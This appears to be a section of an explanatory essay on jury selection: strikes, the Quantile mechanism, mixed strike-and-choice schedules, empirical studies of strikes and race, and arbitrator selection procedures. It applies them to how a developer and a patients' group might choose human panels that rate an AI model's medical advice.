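Moro and Van der Linden give a formula for the size of the effect. With 24 candidates and six strikes a side, all twelve jurors are below the population's midpoint whenever at least 18 of the candidates are. This happens about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% for twelve people drawn at random, so such juries are rare either way.

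Strikes often leave a small panel with every member on the same side of the population's midpoint. If the fifteen raters are a random sample from a large population, this happens on a panel of three about 61% of the time, compared with 25% when three people are drawn at random.

How bad this is depends on how far raters must lean to count as being on one side. The chance that all three raters come from the most developer-friendly third of the population is 3.1% with strikes and 3.7% with a random draw. Strikes thus make a small panel much more likely to lean slightly one way, and a little less likely to lean strongly. Three raters who all lean slightly toward the developer may do little harm if they listen to the evidence, but they could do more if the evidence is evenly balanced, because small leanings then decide the result.

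Flanagan found another imbalance that depends on the voting rule. If convictions must be unanimous, the population is symmetrical and both sides have the same number of strikes, then strikes help the prosecution. For example, two jurors whose probabilities of convicting are 0.2 and 0.8 will both vote to convict 16% of the time, while two jurors at 0.5 will do so 25% of the time. The average leaning is the same, but the pair with similar leanings is less likely to include a holdout.

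Under majority voting, strikes need not change the odds of a verdict. Three raters whose chances of voting for one side are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give each side a majority half of the time, and so do three raters at 0.5. But if a panel had to be unanimous to declare a model unsafe, strikes would help whoever wanted that finding.

### Striking whole panels

Flanagan later proposed that the parties strike whole panels instead of individuals. As Cohen and colleagues describe this 2025 proposal, an official draws an odd number of panels at random, and the two sides strike equal numbers of them until one is left.

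With five panels, each side would strike two. Suppose the draw produces these panels from the fifteen raters: 1, 2 and 6; 3, 5 and 11; 4, 8 and 15; 9, 10 and 14; and 7, 12 and 13. The patients' group strikes the first two panels and the developer strikes the last two, which leaves raters 4, 8 and 15. Rater 15 would have been struck if the sides were striking individual raters, but gets a seat here because rater 4 leans the other way.

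Flanagan's method removes panels that lean heavily to one side without removing every person with strong views. The result still depends on chance, since the parties can choose only among the panels that are drawn.

### The Quantile mechanism

In 2026, Cohen and colleagues proposed the Quantile mechanism, a method of choosing a panel that doesn't depend on luck. One party divides the candidates into as many sets as there are seats, and the other party picks one person from each set.

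The sizes of the sets depend on the number of seats, *k*, and the number of candidates, *n*. If *n* = (2*m* + 1)*k* for some whole number *m*, one set has *m* + 1 people, each of the others has 2*m* + 1, and *m* people are left out. With fifteen raters and three seats, *m* is 2, so the sets have three, five and five people, and two people are left out.

Suppose the patients' group divides the raters into sets, knowing that the developer will pick the most developer-friendly person in each. If it put rater 14 in the same set as rater 4, the developer would pick rater 4. The patients' group therefore does best to keep similar people together. It leaves out raters 1 and 2, and makes sets of raters 3 to 7, 8 to 12 and 13 to 15. The developer picks raters 3, 8 and 13.

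If the developer divides the raters instead, it leaves out 14 and 15 and makes three sets: 1 to 3, 4 to 8 and 9 to 13. The patients' group picks the last person in each set, which again gives 3, 8 and 13, so neither side gains by going first.

The parties can reach the same panel by taking turns, with one side removing people and the other filling the seats:

| Step | Party | Action | Raters still available |
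|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients' group | Removes 1 and 2 | 3 to 15 |
| 2 | Developer | Seats 3 | 4 to 15 |
| 3 | Patients' group | Removes 4, 5, 6 and 7 | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | Developer | Seats 8 | 9 to 15 |
| 5 | Patients' group | Removes 9, 10, 11 and 12 | 13 to 15 |
| 6 | Developer | Seats 13 | 14 and 15, who are not needed |

Cohen and colleagues proved that no other panel of the same size represents the pool as well. Their measure goes through the raters in order, here from 1 to 15, and at each one compares the share of the pool passed so far with the share of the panel passed so far. With ordinary strikes, the gap reaches 0.40 at rater 6, where 40% of the pool has been passed but none of the panel. With raters 3, 8 and 13, the gap is never more than 2/15, or about 0.13.

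The theorem shows that the Quantile mechanism minimises the largest gap, the average gap and the average squared gap, and that any panel with different rankings does strictly worse. In the proof, each seat stands for a block of five neighbouring raters, and the middle rater represents the block best. If rater 4 took the first seat instead of rater 3, three raters would come before the first panel member, and the largest gap would grow to 3/15.

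The advantage over a random draw can be very large. In a simulation with 972 candidates and twelve seats, Cohen and colleagues found that a random sample would need 259 people to match the Quantile mechanism's largest gap on average. Random panels of twelve did much worse than the Quantile mechanism, as did strike-and-replace with three strikes a side and Flanagan's method with seven panels.

Of the nine candidates in the supersonic flight debate, the Quantile mechanism would seat the three with a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of voting for side A. This panel would find for A about 58% of the time, which is closer to the random panel's 54% than to the 65% that strikes produced. It would also include one of the three candidates likely to oppose A.

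The theorem's measure of representation is narrow, however. It uses only the order of the candidates, not the distance between them, so the result would be the same even if raters 14 and 15 were fanatics and rater 13 a mild sceptic. It also places everyone on a single line, so a panel that perfectly represents views about medical risk could consist entirely of people from one country.

The theorem does not show that a representative panel is the right goal, either. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any combination of ranks, there is a version of dividing and choosing that can produce it. To get raters 7, 8 and 9, for example, the developer would name overlapping sets of seven, eight and nine people, and the patients' group would pick one from each. Those who design the procedure therefore have to choose between a panel of moderates and a panel with a spread of views.

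### Mixing strikes with positive choices

Takatsuji started from a different complaint, that strikes don't let a party protect a group it cares about. Suppose the patients' group wants nurses on the panel, and five of the fifteen raters have worked as nurses. A proportionate panel would include at least one of them, but the developer has six strikes and can remove all five.

Letting the parties choose people instead of striking them causes the opposite problem. One side must get at least two of the three choices. If that is the patients' group, it can seat two nurses. That leaves at most one seat for the ten of the fifteen raters who are not nurses, and they should have at least two.

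There is some evidence that parties pick unusual examples when they can. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of the lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, in which each side chose some cases for early trials. The plaintiffs' choices differed significantly from a random selection, but the defendants' did not. The study covered only one set of lawsuits, and the parties were choosing cases rather than people.

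Takatsuji's solution is to alternate between strikes and choices, so that neither side can build up enough of one to overwhelm the other side's use of the other. The following schedule does this for the fifteen raters and still gives each party six strikes:

1. Each party strikes four people.
2. The developer seats one person, and then the patients' group seats one.
3. Each party strikes two more people.
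4. The one person left takes the third seat.

The developer can strike only four nurses before the patients' group makes its choice, so the patients' group can always seat the fifth. The developer can likewise guarantee at least two panel members who are not nurses by striking four nurses in the first round. That leaves only one nurse for the patients' group to choose, so the other two seats go to people who are not nurses.

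If the parties follow the ranking, the developer first strikes raters 12 to 15 and the patients' group strikes 1 to 4. The developer seats rater 5 and the patients' group seats rater 11. The developer then strikes 9 and 10, the patients' group strikes 6 and 7, and rater 8 takes the last seat.

Takatsuji proved exactly which schedules guarantee proportionality. Let *a* be the number of choices one party has made so far and *b* the number of strikes the other party has made. For fifteen candidates and three seats, a schedule guarantees proportionality if and only if *b* always stays above 4*a* − 5 and below 4*a* + 5, whichever party's choices are counted. Each party may therefore make at most four strikes before its opponent's first choice, and must make between four and eight before its opponent's second.

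The general rule replaces 4 with (*P* − *J*)/*J* and 5 with *P*/*J*, where *P* is the number of candidates and *J* is the number of seats. Takatsuji also proved that a suitable schedule exists for any pool size, any panel size and any division of the choices between the parties.

A stricter version protects smaller groups. With three seats, it guarantees a seat to any group that makes up more than a quarter of the pool, which means at least four of fifteen raters. The schedule above can meet this standard if each party makes three strikes before the first choices and three afterwards, instead of four and two. Raters 4, 8 and 12 then take the seats.

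### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method does when the parties have opposite preferences.

| Method | Raters seated | Largest gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six strikes a side | 7, 8, 9 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Four strikes each before choosing | 5, 8, 11 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Three strikes each before choosing | 4, 8, 12 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Quantile mechanism | 3, 8, 13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

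Rater 8 is on all four panels, and the methods differ only in how far the other two raters are from the middle. With ordinary strikes, the other two hold nearly the same views as rater 8, so the panel's range of views is hardly wider than one person's.

The two proposals from 2026 are more similar than they look. In its turn-taking form, the Quantile mechanism gives one party all the strikes and the other all the choices. Two strikes come before the first choice, six before the second and ten before the third. These numbers are within Takatsuji's limits, so the Quantile mechanism also guarantees the nurses a seat, provided that the party that wants them on the panel uses its turns to get them one.

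For a three-seat panel, Takatsuji's guarantee is that a party can ensure the share of the panel it dislikes never exceeds the share of the pool it dislikes by as much as a third, wherever it draws the line between judges it likes and dislikes. Under the stricter version, the limit is a quarter. This is weaker than the optimality theorem's promise of the most representative panel, but it holds whatever the opponent wants and however the opponent plays. The optimality theorem needs two opponents who agree on the ranking.

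A developer and a critic may also find the mixed schedule easier to accept, because both get to strike and choose. Under the Quantile mechanism, one party only strikes and the other only chooses. The result is the same whichever party has which role, but the party that only strikes might not believe it.

### More than two parties

Everything so far assumes two parties. Suppose instead that a patients' group, a doctors' association and the developer each get four strikes, and the doctors share the developer's preferences. The two allies strike raters 8 to 15 and the patients' group strikes 1 to 4, so the seats go to 5, 6 and 7 instead of 7, 8 and 9. Giving each party the same number of strikes gives more power to the view that more parties share.

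Better methods cannot fully solve this. Takatsuji gives an example with four candidates, two seats and six parties, each of which likes a different pair of candidates. Every party likes half of the pool, so each should get at least one of the two seats. But whichever pair is seated, one party likes only the other two candidates and gets neither seat.

This means no method can guarantee proportionality to six or more parties. For three, four or five parties, Takatsuji shows only that mixtures of strikes and choices cannot always achieve it, because each party must allow for all the others combining against it. Some other kind of method might still work. No method can meet the stricter standard for three parties.

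### Parties that agree about some candidates

The developer and the patients' group may also both want to strike the same person, such as a rater who clicks at random, and each would prefer that the other use a strike to do it. In the standard model, two opponents never want to strike the same person.

Takatsuji gives an example with one seat and three candidates. The developer likes X best, then Y, then Z. The patients' group likes Y best, then X, then Z. Both submit their rankings to an official, who strikes the developer's lowest-ranked candidate, then the patients' group's lowest-ranked of the remaining two, and gives the seat to the one left. If both are honest, the official strikes Z for the developer and X for the patients' group, and Y gets the seat. But if the developer pretends to like Y least, the official strikes Y for the developer and Z for the patients' group, and the developer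 gets X.

The official's method never seats a person while leaving out someone whom both parties ranked higher. A party that ranks its favoured group first also keeps its guarantee of proportionality, even if the other party lies. But because the parties may lie, an official could not rely on the rankings to learn which raters both sides thought careless.

Cohen and colleagues examined the Quantile mechanism when the parties' rankings differ but are not opposite. Each party does at least as well, by its own ranking, as it would against a party with the opposite ranking, though the panel may no longer be the most representative one. The party that divides the candidates into sets can divide them exactly as before, and may prefer the candidates the other party now picks from each set. The party that picks may face a division that is less unfavorable to it.

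Mutual strikes reassure the parties more than anyone else. For example, a developer and a professional body might both prefer raters who tolerate technical language, and neither would protect the raters who represent ordinary patients from being struck.

### What the parties know

The most doubtful assumption is that both parties know how every candidate leans. Early work relaxed it only slightly. *Optimal Peremptory Challenges in Trials by Juries* (Roth, Kadane and DeGroot, 1977) let the two lawyers disagree about how likely a juror was to convict, but assumed that each knew the other's estimate. *Optimal Challenges for Selection* (DeGroot and Kadane, 1980) allowed more general preferences, but also assumed that each side knew the other's.

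Recent research on real trials still relies on strong assumptions about what lawyers know. In the model in *Down to the Last Strike* (2025), differences in lawyers' skill leave the final jury unchanged only if every lawyer correctly identifies how each juror would respond to the case. Parties choosing raters would often have only a questionnaire, which predicts individual ratings poorly.

If both sides are equally ignorant, their strikes are close to random and do little good or harm. Unequal knowledge is a bigger problem. Revesz argues in *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge* that American lawyers can identify liberal jurors from their demographics more easily than conservative ones. Giving each side the same number of strikes would then remove more liberals and probably produce more conservative juries, which would disadvantage criminal defendants and people suing for injuries.

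Suppose the developer has worked with the fifteen raters for months and knows how each one leans, while the patients' group knows only their names. The developer strikes 10 to 15. The patients' group then strikes six of the remaining nine at random. The panel's expected average rank falls from 8 to 5, a clear shift towards the developer, even though both sides had six strikes.

The Quantile mechanism does not protect against this. If the patients' group removes people at random and the developer makes informed choices, the average rank falls to about 3.3. The optimality theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that each party uses its knowledge against the other.

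Cohen and colleagues suggest a different method for when only one party knows the ranking. That party divides the candidates into equal sets, and a random draw picks one person from each. If the developer is the informed party and makes three sets of five, every candidate has a one-in-five chance of a seat however they are grouped. The developer cannot shift the panel's average leaning in its favour.

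The developer can affect only how much the result varies. If it dislikes risk, it will group the raters in order, as 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. The gap is then at most 0.27, compared with 0.40 when two fully informed parties use six strikes each. A developer that prefers risk could mix the sets, but this would be as likely to help the patients' group as the developer.

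## What have strikes done in real jury trials?

In real trials, strikes sometimes change the verdict. But lawyers are erratic at choosing whom to strike, and some prosecutors have struck Black jurors at several times the rate of white ones. The models in the last section assume that both sides know how every candidate leans and strike people only for their leanings, but neither assumption is very accurate in court.

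### Struck jurors who stayed for the trial

Struck jurors normally go home, so nobody learns how they would have voted. *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (Zeisel and Diamond, 1978) reports how struck jurors voted in 12 criminal trials at a federal court in Illinois, where the judges asked them to stay on as a shadow jury. The shadow jurors sat in the front row of the public seats, saw the exhibits, left the room whenever the real jury did and voted by secret ballot at the end. They sat through the actual trials, although *Down to the Last Strike* describes them as having received abridged facts.

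Zeisel and Diamond then worked out who would have served without strikes, usually the first twelve people called whom the judge had not removed for cause. Some of these people had been struck, and the experiment had recorded most of their votes. The others had served on the real jury. The researchers usually knew only how that whole jury had split on its first ballot, so they assumed these jurors had split in the same proportion. Finally, they used records of 225 earlier trials to estimate the chance of conviction from each first ballot.

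The largest effect came in the trial of a politician accused of extortion and tax evasion. Without strikes, about eight of the twelve jurors would have initially favoured conviction, which implies an 84% chance of a guilty verdict. On the real jury only four did, which implies a 12% chance, and the jury acquitted.

In seven of the trials, strikes hardly changed the chance of a conviction. In the other five, they lowered it by 13 to 72 percentage points, though they changed which verdict was more likely in only two.

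The judges said they would have convicted in all five trials. They called three of the acquittals "without merit", all in the trials where strikes had changed the odds most. These opinions are the closest the experiment comes to evidence about accuracy, and they do not favour strikes. But a judge's opinion does not prove guilt, and two of the three trials, over draft evasion and a stolen television set, would probably have ended in acquittal even without strikes.

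All five shifts helped the defence, which had ten strikes to the prosecution's six in most of the trials. Defence lawyers also used their strikes better. Zeisel and Diamond scored each lawyer's strikes from −100 (worst possible) to +100 (best possible), with 0 meaning that the strikes left the balance of the pool unchanged. Defence lawyers averaged +17.0, while prosecutors averaged −0.5, about what they would have scored by striking people at random.

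Individual scores ranged from −62 to +62. In the politician's trial, the prosecutor scored −61 by striking too many people who would have voted to convict. Those strikes helped the defense, whereas the theory of mutual strikes relies on the two sides' efforts balancing out.

The lawyers had little information about the jurors. The judges asked the questions, about such things as address, occupation, children's ages and earlier jury service. Questionnaires of this kind do little to predict how an individual AI rater will score an answer, and they seem to have been no better at predicting what jurors would do. Zeisel and Diamond recommended asking jurors more questions in open court, so that luck and private knowledge would matter less.

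Twelve trials are too few to show how often strikes matter, and these may have been unusual. The judge agreed with the jury in only half of them, compared with about 69% of trials in earlier research.

The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about mock juries. For most trials, Zeisel and Diamond formed a second shadow jury from people left in the pool who had not been questioned individually. Of these people, 80% voted guilty, compared with 64% of the real and struck jurors combined. They may have been harsher because no one's liberty depended on their votes, or because they had missed the questioning that shows jurors how serious the task is.

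If the struck jurors were also harsher for the first reason, the experiment exaggerates how many convictions the strikes prevented. Zeisel and Diamond thought this unlikely, because 66% of struck jurors voted guilty, only slightly more than the 61% of real jurors who did. The defence made 54 of the 85 strikes in this comparison, so one would expect the struck group to contain more people inclined to convict.

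### How someone can affect a jury without joining it

Courts assign people to jury pools at random, so researchers can also compare trials whose pools differed by chance. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2010) compared such trials in Sarasota and Lake counties in Florida. Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared, even if that person did not serve on the jury.

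Strikes are one possible explanation. Suppose a pool has twelve people, ranked from 1, the least willing to convict, to 12, the most willing. Each side has three strikes. If everyone is white, the prosecutor strikes 1, 2 and 3, the defence strikes 10, 11 and 12, and the other six form the jury. Now suppose person 7 is Black and the prosecutor assumes he will favour a Black defendant. The prosecutor strikes 1, 2 and 7 instead, so person 3 joins the jury, which is still all white but more lenient than the first one.

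This makes it hard to judge a strike procedure only by who ends up on the panel. A party that strikes one person has one fewer strike to use on others.

Later researchers used the same approach for other characteristics. *Down to the Last Strike* reports that Hoekstra and Street studied two other Florida counties in 2021. They found that raising the expected share of jurors of the defendant's gender by about ten percentage points reduced convictions on drug charges by 18 points. Anwar and colleagues found in 2014 that juries drawn from older pools convicted more often, and that prosecutors tended to strike younger people and defence lawyers older ones.

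### Defendants who ran out of strikes

Court records usually give a juror's race, age and gender, but lawyers also notice how people answer questions and whether they seem annoyed. In *Down to the Last Strike*, Scott Kostyshak and Neel Sukhatme used the number of strikes lawyers made as a clue to what they saw. A defence lawyer who dislikes many people in the pool tends to use more strikes, so a defendant who has used every strike has probably drawn a worse pool than one who stopped with one strike left.

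The study covered 567 cases from a large, racially diverse Florida county between 2015 and 2017. Each side had three strikes for a misdemeanour, six for most felonies and ten if the defendant might face life in prison. Both sides questioned the whole pool before striking anyone, so they knew who would replace a struck juror. Defendants used every strike in 31% of cases and all but one in 21%.

Defendants who ran out of strikes were about 12 percentage points more likely to be convicted. The difference was about 19 points for Black defendants and 4 to 7 points for everyone else, though the smaller difference could be chance. The gap between these two differences was not statistically significant either, so the study does not establish that running out of strikes matters more for Black defendants. Conviction rates did not change significantly when prosecutors ran out.

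These figures measure how much chance in jury selection matters. They do not compare trials with strikes to trials without them. Chance still mattered a good deal in these cases after both sides had done what they could to improve the jury.

The results also suggest that defence lawyers can recognise a bad pool, which is more encouraging than the scores in Zeisel and Diamond's experiment. Both findings could be right, because a lawyer might sense that a pool is hostile without being able to pick out its most hostile members. The Florida lawyers were also able to question jurors themselves, which may have helped them.

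All this assumes that the two groups of cases were alike apart from their juries. But a less skilled lawyer might use more strikes and also lose more trials, or a lawyer with a weak case might use more strikes out of desperation. Kostyshak and Sukhatme found much the same effect when they looked only at defendants with public defenders. The effect also remained when they controlled for the judge, the charges and the evidence described in police affidavits, such as confessions and forensic tests. When they controlled for each lawyer's identity, the estimates were similar in size but often no longer statistically significant, because there were too few cases per lawyer.

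The study also compared defendants who stopped one strike short of the limit with those who stopped two short, and found almost no difference in convictions. If weak cases simply led lawyers to use more strikes, one might expect convictions to rise gradually with each strike, not jump at the limit.

That check is not decisive, because a lawyer who wants eight strikes but has only six will use all six, whether the jury pool is hostile or the case is weak. Either situation could therefore produce the jump at the limit. The comparison of evidence is more reassuring, although an affidavit written at the time of arrest may not show how strong the case was by trial.

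Kostyshak and Sukhatme argue that both sides should perhaps have more strikes, because a defendant could then offset more of an unlucky draw of jurors, and similar defendants would get more similar results. Their evidence is indirect, since the limits on strikes did not change during the study. More strikes for both sides would also let prosecutors remove more of the people a defendant wants to keep. In simulations by Moro and Van der Linden, extra strikes excluded more of the extreme jurors but reduced minority representation.

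Even if more strikes made verdicts more consistent, the verdicts might not be more accurate. Kostyshak and Sukhatme acknowledge that they cannot tell which defendants were guilty. The limit on strikes also doesn't matter everywhere. Lawyers in New Jersey almost never use all their strikes, according to a report published by New Jersey Courts.

### Strikes and race

Some lawyers strike jurors in strongly racial patterns. In about 305 criminal trials in one Mississippi court district between 1992 and 2017, prosecutors struck Black jurors at 4.5 times the rate of white jurors. Reporters at American Public Media collected the trial records, and *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) recounts the finding. The ratio alone does not prove a racial motive, because Black and white jurors may have answered the lawyers' questions differently,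 but the difference would have to be large to explain the ratio.

Defence lawyers' strikes also follow racial patterns. Flanagan found that in North Carolina, prosecutors tended to strike Black jurors and defence lawyers tended to strike white ones. Diamond, Peery and colleagues (2009), in *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, studied 277 civil trials in which each side's strikes were related to jurors' race or ethnicity, but the opposing strikes offset each other and had no overall effect on the make-up of the juries.

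Suppose a pool of 24 people includes four who are Black, and each side has six strikes. The prosecutor strikes two Black people and four white people, and the defence strikes six white people. The jury of twelve then has two Black members, the same proportion as the pool, even though the prosecutor struck Black people at two and a half times the rate of white people. But if the prosecutor strikes all four Black people, the defence has no way to put any of them on the jury, so a small minority cannot rely on the other side's strikes to protect it. Even when the totals balance, a person struck because of race has lost the chance to serve.

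Diamond and colleagues found that jury size affected diversity much more than strikes did, and they concluded that the best way to promote diversity was to return to juries of twelve. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, 28% of random juries of twelve will have no member from it, compared with 53% of juries of six and 73% of panels of three.

The National Center for State Courts describes a similar pattern in a two-year study of 133 California trials, where juries of eight were more than twice as likely as juries of twelve to have one Black member or none. Many panels that rate AI systems have only three to five people, so adding seats could do more for their diversity than changing the rules about strikes.

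### Why the ban on racial strikes is hard to enforce

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that lawyers may not strike jurors because of their race. It later extended the rule to gender. If one side suspects a violation, it can object, and the lawyer who made the strike must then give a neutral reason. The objecting side can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it is.

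This procedure is weak because almost anything can count as a neutral reason. One Mississippi prosecutor explained striking a Black man by saying, "He has an earring in his ear." Shastri and colleagues note that judges have also accepted vague reasons such as low intelligence. To reject a reason, the judge has to conclude that the lawyer is hiding a racial motive, usually on the evidence of a single trial. In Florida, if the judge disallows a strike, the lawyer can use it on someone else.

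A pattern of striking jurors by race may become clear only over many trials. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the same murders. Four trials ended in convictions and death sentences, all of which courts later overturned. In 2019 the Supreme Court described the prosecutor's "relentless, determined effort to rid the jury of black individuals". Seven people had needed almost a year to assemble the records of strikes in the prosecutor's district.

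When the Court decided *Batson*, Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that discrimination would continue as long as strikes did. *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona* concludes that he was right, because objections under *Batson* rarely succeed. Some states have made these objections easier to win, for example by listing reasons for striking a juror that courts should presume invalid.

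To limit strikes based on race, some judges use strike-and-replace, an order of selection that makes it harder for a lawyer to plan a jury's racial makeup.

In 7 BC, Augustus issued an edict for capital trials in Cyrene that required half of the jury candidates to be Greek and half Roman. The accused could dismiss three people, as long as they were not all Greek or all Roman. Zeisel and Diamond mention this only as history, but such a rule is much easier to enforce than *Batson*, because an official only has to count and doesn't have to judge motives. It would not stop someone from striking an individual for a discriminatory reason, though, and the authorities would have to decide in advance which groups to protect.

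### Places that abolished strikes

England and Wales abolished strikes for the defence in 1988, after complaints that co-defendants were pooling their strikes to shape the jury. The prosecution kept a limited power to set jurors aside. Strikes had never been as central there as in the United States, and Zeisel and Diamond wrote a decade before the abolition that English lawyers almost never used them.

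Canada abolished strikes in 2019. The year before, a jury in Saskatchewan had acquitted Gerald Stanley, a white farmer, in the death of Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. Stanley's lawyers had struck several potential jurors who appeared to be Indigenous. The case drew attention to the harm that a defendant's strikes can do when the victim belongs to a minority.

The clearest measurements come from Arizona, which in 2022 became the first American state to eliminate strikes. In *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report that minority representation on juries increased, with no surge in convictions, mistrials or trial length. McMurdie was one of the two judges who had proposed the change. Also, a before-and-after comparison of one state cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in who answered jury summonses.

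Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, compared Arizona's Maricopa County with New Mexico. Immediately after Arizona abolished peremptory strikes, the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants in Maricopa County fell by about 13 percentage points relative to New Mexico. They found no sign that the change had affected which cases went to trial. The gap seemed to narrow mainly in the courtrooms of judges where it had been widest.

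A smaller gap is evidence of more equal treatment, but not necessarily of more accurate verdicts. The gap can shrink because juries convict fewer Hispanic defendants, convict more of the others, or do both.

The Florida and Arizona results may be compatible, even though minority defendants seemed to need more strikes in Florida and the gap narrowed in Arizona when everyone lost them. A defendant can benefit from each of his own strikes and still be better off if neither side has any, as long as the prosecutor's strikes hurt him more than his own help him. The Florida study could not detect this, because prosecutors had strikes in every case. If this is what happened, the Florida evidence supports extra strikes for defendants more than it supports extra strikes for both sides. The two studies also concern different groups of defendants, which may explain why their results differ.

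Arizona's judges and lawyers disagree about the state's abolition of peremptory challenges. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 195 of them in *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*. Judges tended to support abolition, largely because they thought it made jury selection more efficient. Trial lawyers regretted losing control over who sat on the jury and thought trials seemed less fair as a result.

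### The case for keeping strikes

Defenders of strikes usually argue first that strikes make juries more impartial. In Ford's (2010) summary, a jury without jurors at the extremes can listen to either side. Zeisel and Diamond's results weaken this argument, since lawyers cannot reliably remove hostile jurors they cannot identify. The argument is stronger where the parties can question prospective jurors at length.

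They also see strikes as a last resort when a judge wrongly refuses a challenge for cause. For example, a juror may reveal a bias and then promise to be fair, and the judge may accept the promise. Supporters of an Arizona bill to restore strikes in criminal trials made this argument, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022). Local prosecutors backed the bill, and a state House committee approved it by six votes to four.

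Such mistakes surely happen, but the evidence does not suggest that lawyers routinely need strikes to correct them. The report from New Jersey Courts found no sign of such a need in that state, where people in criminal cases most often left the pool through challenges for cause. In the Florida county, judges removed 31% of potential jurors for cause on their own initiative, while the two sides removed another 5% through challenges for cause and 21% through strikes. Lawyers asked for so few removals for cause that most of their strikes can hardly have corrected a judge's mistake, unless they had given up asking.

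The American Society of Trial Consultants' *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* argues that discrimination has better remedies than abolishing the challenges. The society's members help lawyers choose juries, so they have a professional interest in keeping them. Still, the Mississippi figures come from a place where the courts enforced *Batson* poorly, so they do not show what strikes would do under a stronger rule.

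Zeisel and Diamond offer a more basic reason for allowing unexplained strikes. Everyone's experience shapes how they see the evidence, and no clear line separates prejudice from the ordinary values that jurors are supposed to bring with them. A party may have good grounds to distrust a prospective juror but be unable to prove them to a judge. But when lawyers don't have to explain their strikes, they can also remove someone over an earring.

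## What does arbitration show about letting parties pick the judge?

Arbitrators resemble paid AI raters more closely than jurors do, because they earn a fee for each case and usually hope for another. The parties can often rank candidates as well as strike them. Despite some gamesmanship, this selection process works tolerably when both sides know the candidates equally well. But if one side knows them better, it tends to get friendlier arbitrators, and every arbitrator who wants more work has a reason to favor that side.

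### Striking and ranking five names

Suppose the developer and the patients' group need one person to decide whether a model's medical advice is safe, and an official sends both the same five names. In the version of veto-rank that de Clippel and colleagues studied, each party strikes two names and gives the other three people 2, 1 and 0 points in order of preference. Neither party sees the other's answers. The official removes everyone either party struck, adds up the points for the rest and appoints the person with the highest total, drawing lots if there is a tie.

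If the two parties rank the candidates in exactly opposite order, neither can gain by lying about its preferences when the other is honest. Each strikes the two candidates it likes least, and the one in the middle becomes the arbitrator.

Honesty may not be a party's best strategy when the parties agree about some of the candidates. Suppose the developer's order of preference is Ames, Boyd, Cole, Dean, Ellis, and the patients' group's is the same except that Boyd comes before Ames. If both are honest, both strike Dean and Ellis, and Ames and Boyd tie with three points each.

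The developer can improve on that coin toss. The patients' group is going to strike Dean anyway, so the developer can use its own strike on Boyd instead. That leaves Ames and Cole, and Ames wins by three points to one. But the patients' group can play the same trick on Ames, and both parties suffer if both try it:

| Developer strikes | Patients' group strikes | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, Ellis | Dean, Ellis | Ames or Boyd, by lot |
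| Boyd, Ellis | Dean, Ellis | Ames |
| Boyd, Ellis | Ames, Ellis | Cole |
| Boyd, Cole | Ames, Dean | Ellis |

In the third row, both parties would have been happier with either Ames or Boyd. In the last row, each party leaves Ellis for the other to strike, and they end up with the person they both like least.

### Why taking turns works better

De Clippel and colleagues judge a procedure by two standards. It should never appoint one person when both parties prefer another on the list, and it should give each party someone at least as good as the middle name in that party's own ranking. Veto-rank always meets both standards if both parties veto and rank honestly.

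If the parties know each other's preferences and act on them, no procedure in which they answer simultaneously can guarantee both standards for every pair of rankings. The proof builds on a 1978 theorem. Any simultaneous procedure that always meets the first standard must let one party dictate the outcome, and that party's favourite may be at the bottom of the other's list, which fails the second standard. A separate argument extends the result to procedures that draw lots.

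Taking turns avoids the problem. In shortlisting with five names, one party picks three and the other appoints one of them. If the developer goes first, it shortlists Ames, its favourite among the three people the patients' group likes best, along with Dean and Ellis, the two the group likes least. The patients' group then appoints Ames. If the patients' group goes first, Boyd gets the job by the same reasoning. Going first is an advantage here, so a coin toss would have to decide who does.

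Shortlisting always meets both standards if each party pursues its own interest. Any other two-step method that always met both standards, whichever party went first, would have to appoint the same people.

The case against veto-rank is weaker when neither party knows how the other ranks the candidates. De Clippel and colleagues cite a 1986 working paper by Bloom and Cavanagh, which found that honesty is a stable strategy under veto-rank if each party thinks its opponent is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. A developer that leaves Dean for the other side to strike has to be fairly sure that the other side will do it.

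### Testing both methods on students

De Clippel and colleagues tested the two methods on 158 undergraduates at New York University, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. The students chose among five options worth from nothing to $1.00, in steps of 25 cents, and an option was usually worth different amounts to the two players. Each student played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners, ten for each of four pairs of rankings.

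In the table, an outcome is poor if both players preferred some other option, or if either player got something worse than their middle choice. The honesty figures are for veto-rank.

| How the rankings compare | Honest players | Poor outcomes, veto-rank | Poor outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed on the top two only | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on the top three, with a shared second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
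| Partly opposed, with one player's favourite the other's last choice | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Most of the dishonest players seem to have had a plan. With the second pair of rankings, the one in the Ames and Boyd example, 69% of them made a best reply to an honest opponent.

Practice helped only when the two sides' rankings were exactly opposed. Under veto-rank, poor outcomes with those rankings fell from 41% among students who met them early in the session to 11% among those who met them late. With each of the other three pairs of rankings, poor outcomes were slightly more common late in the session. Lawyers who use veto-rank often may therefore do no better than beginners, since even if they know the tricks, they still can't know whether the other side will use the same ones.

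Shortlisting also had a weakness. With the third pair of rankings, the first player could offer their favourite alongside two options that both players disliked. Some partners then chose a disliked option, which cost them money but punished the first player for leaving out the compromise. Partners did this much less often with the second pair, where no compromise was available.

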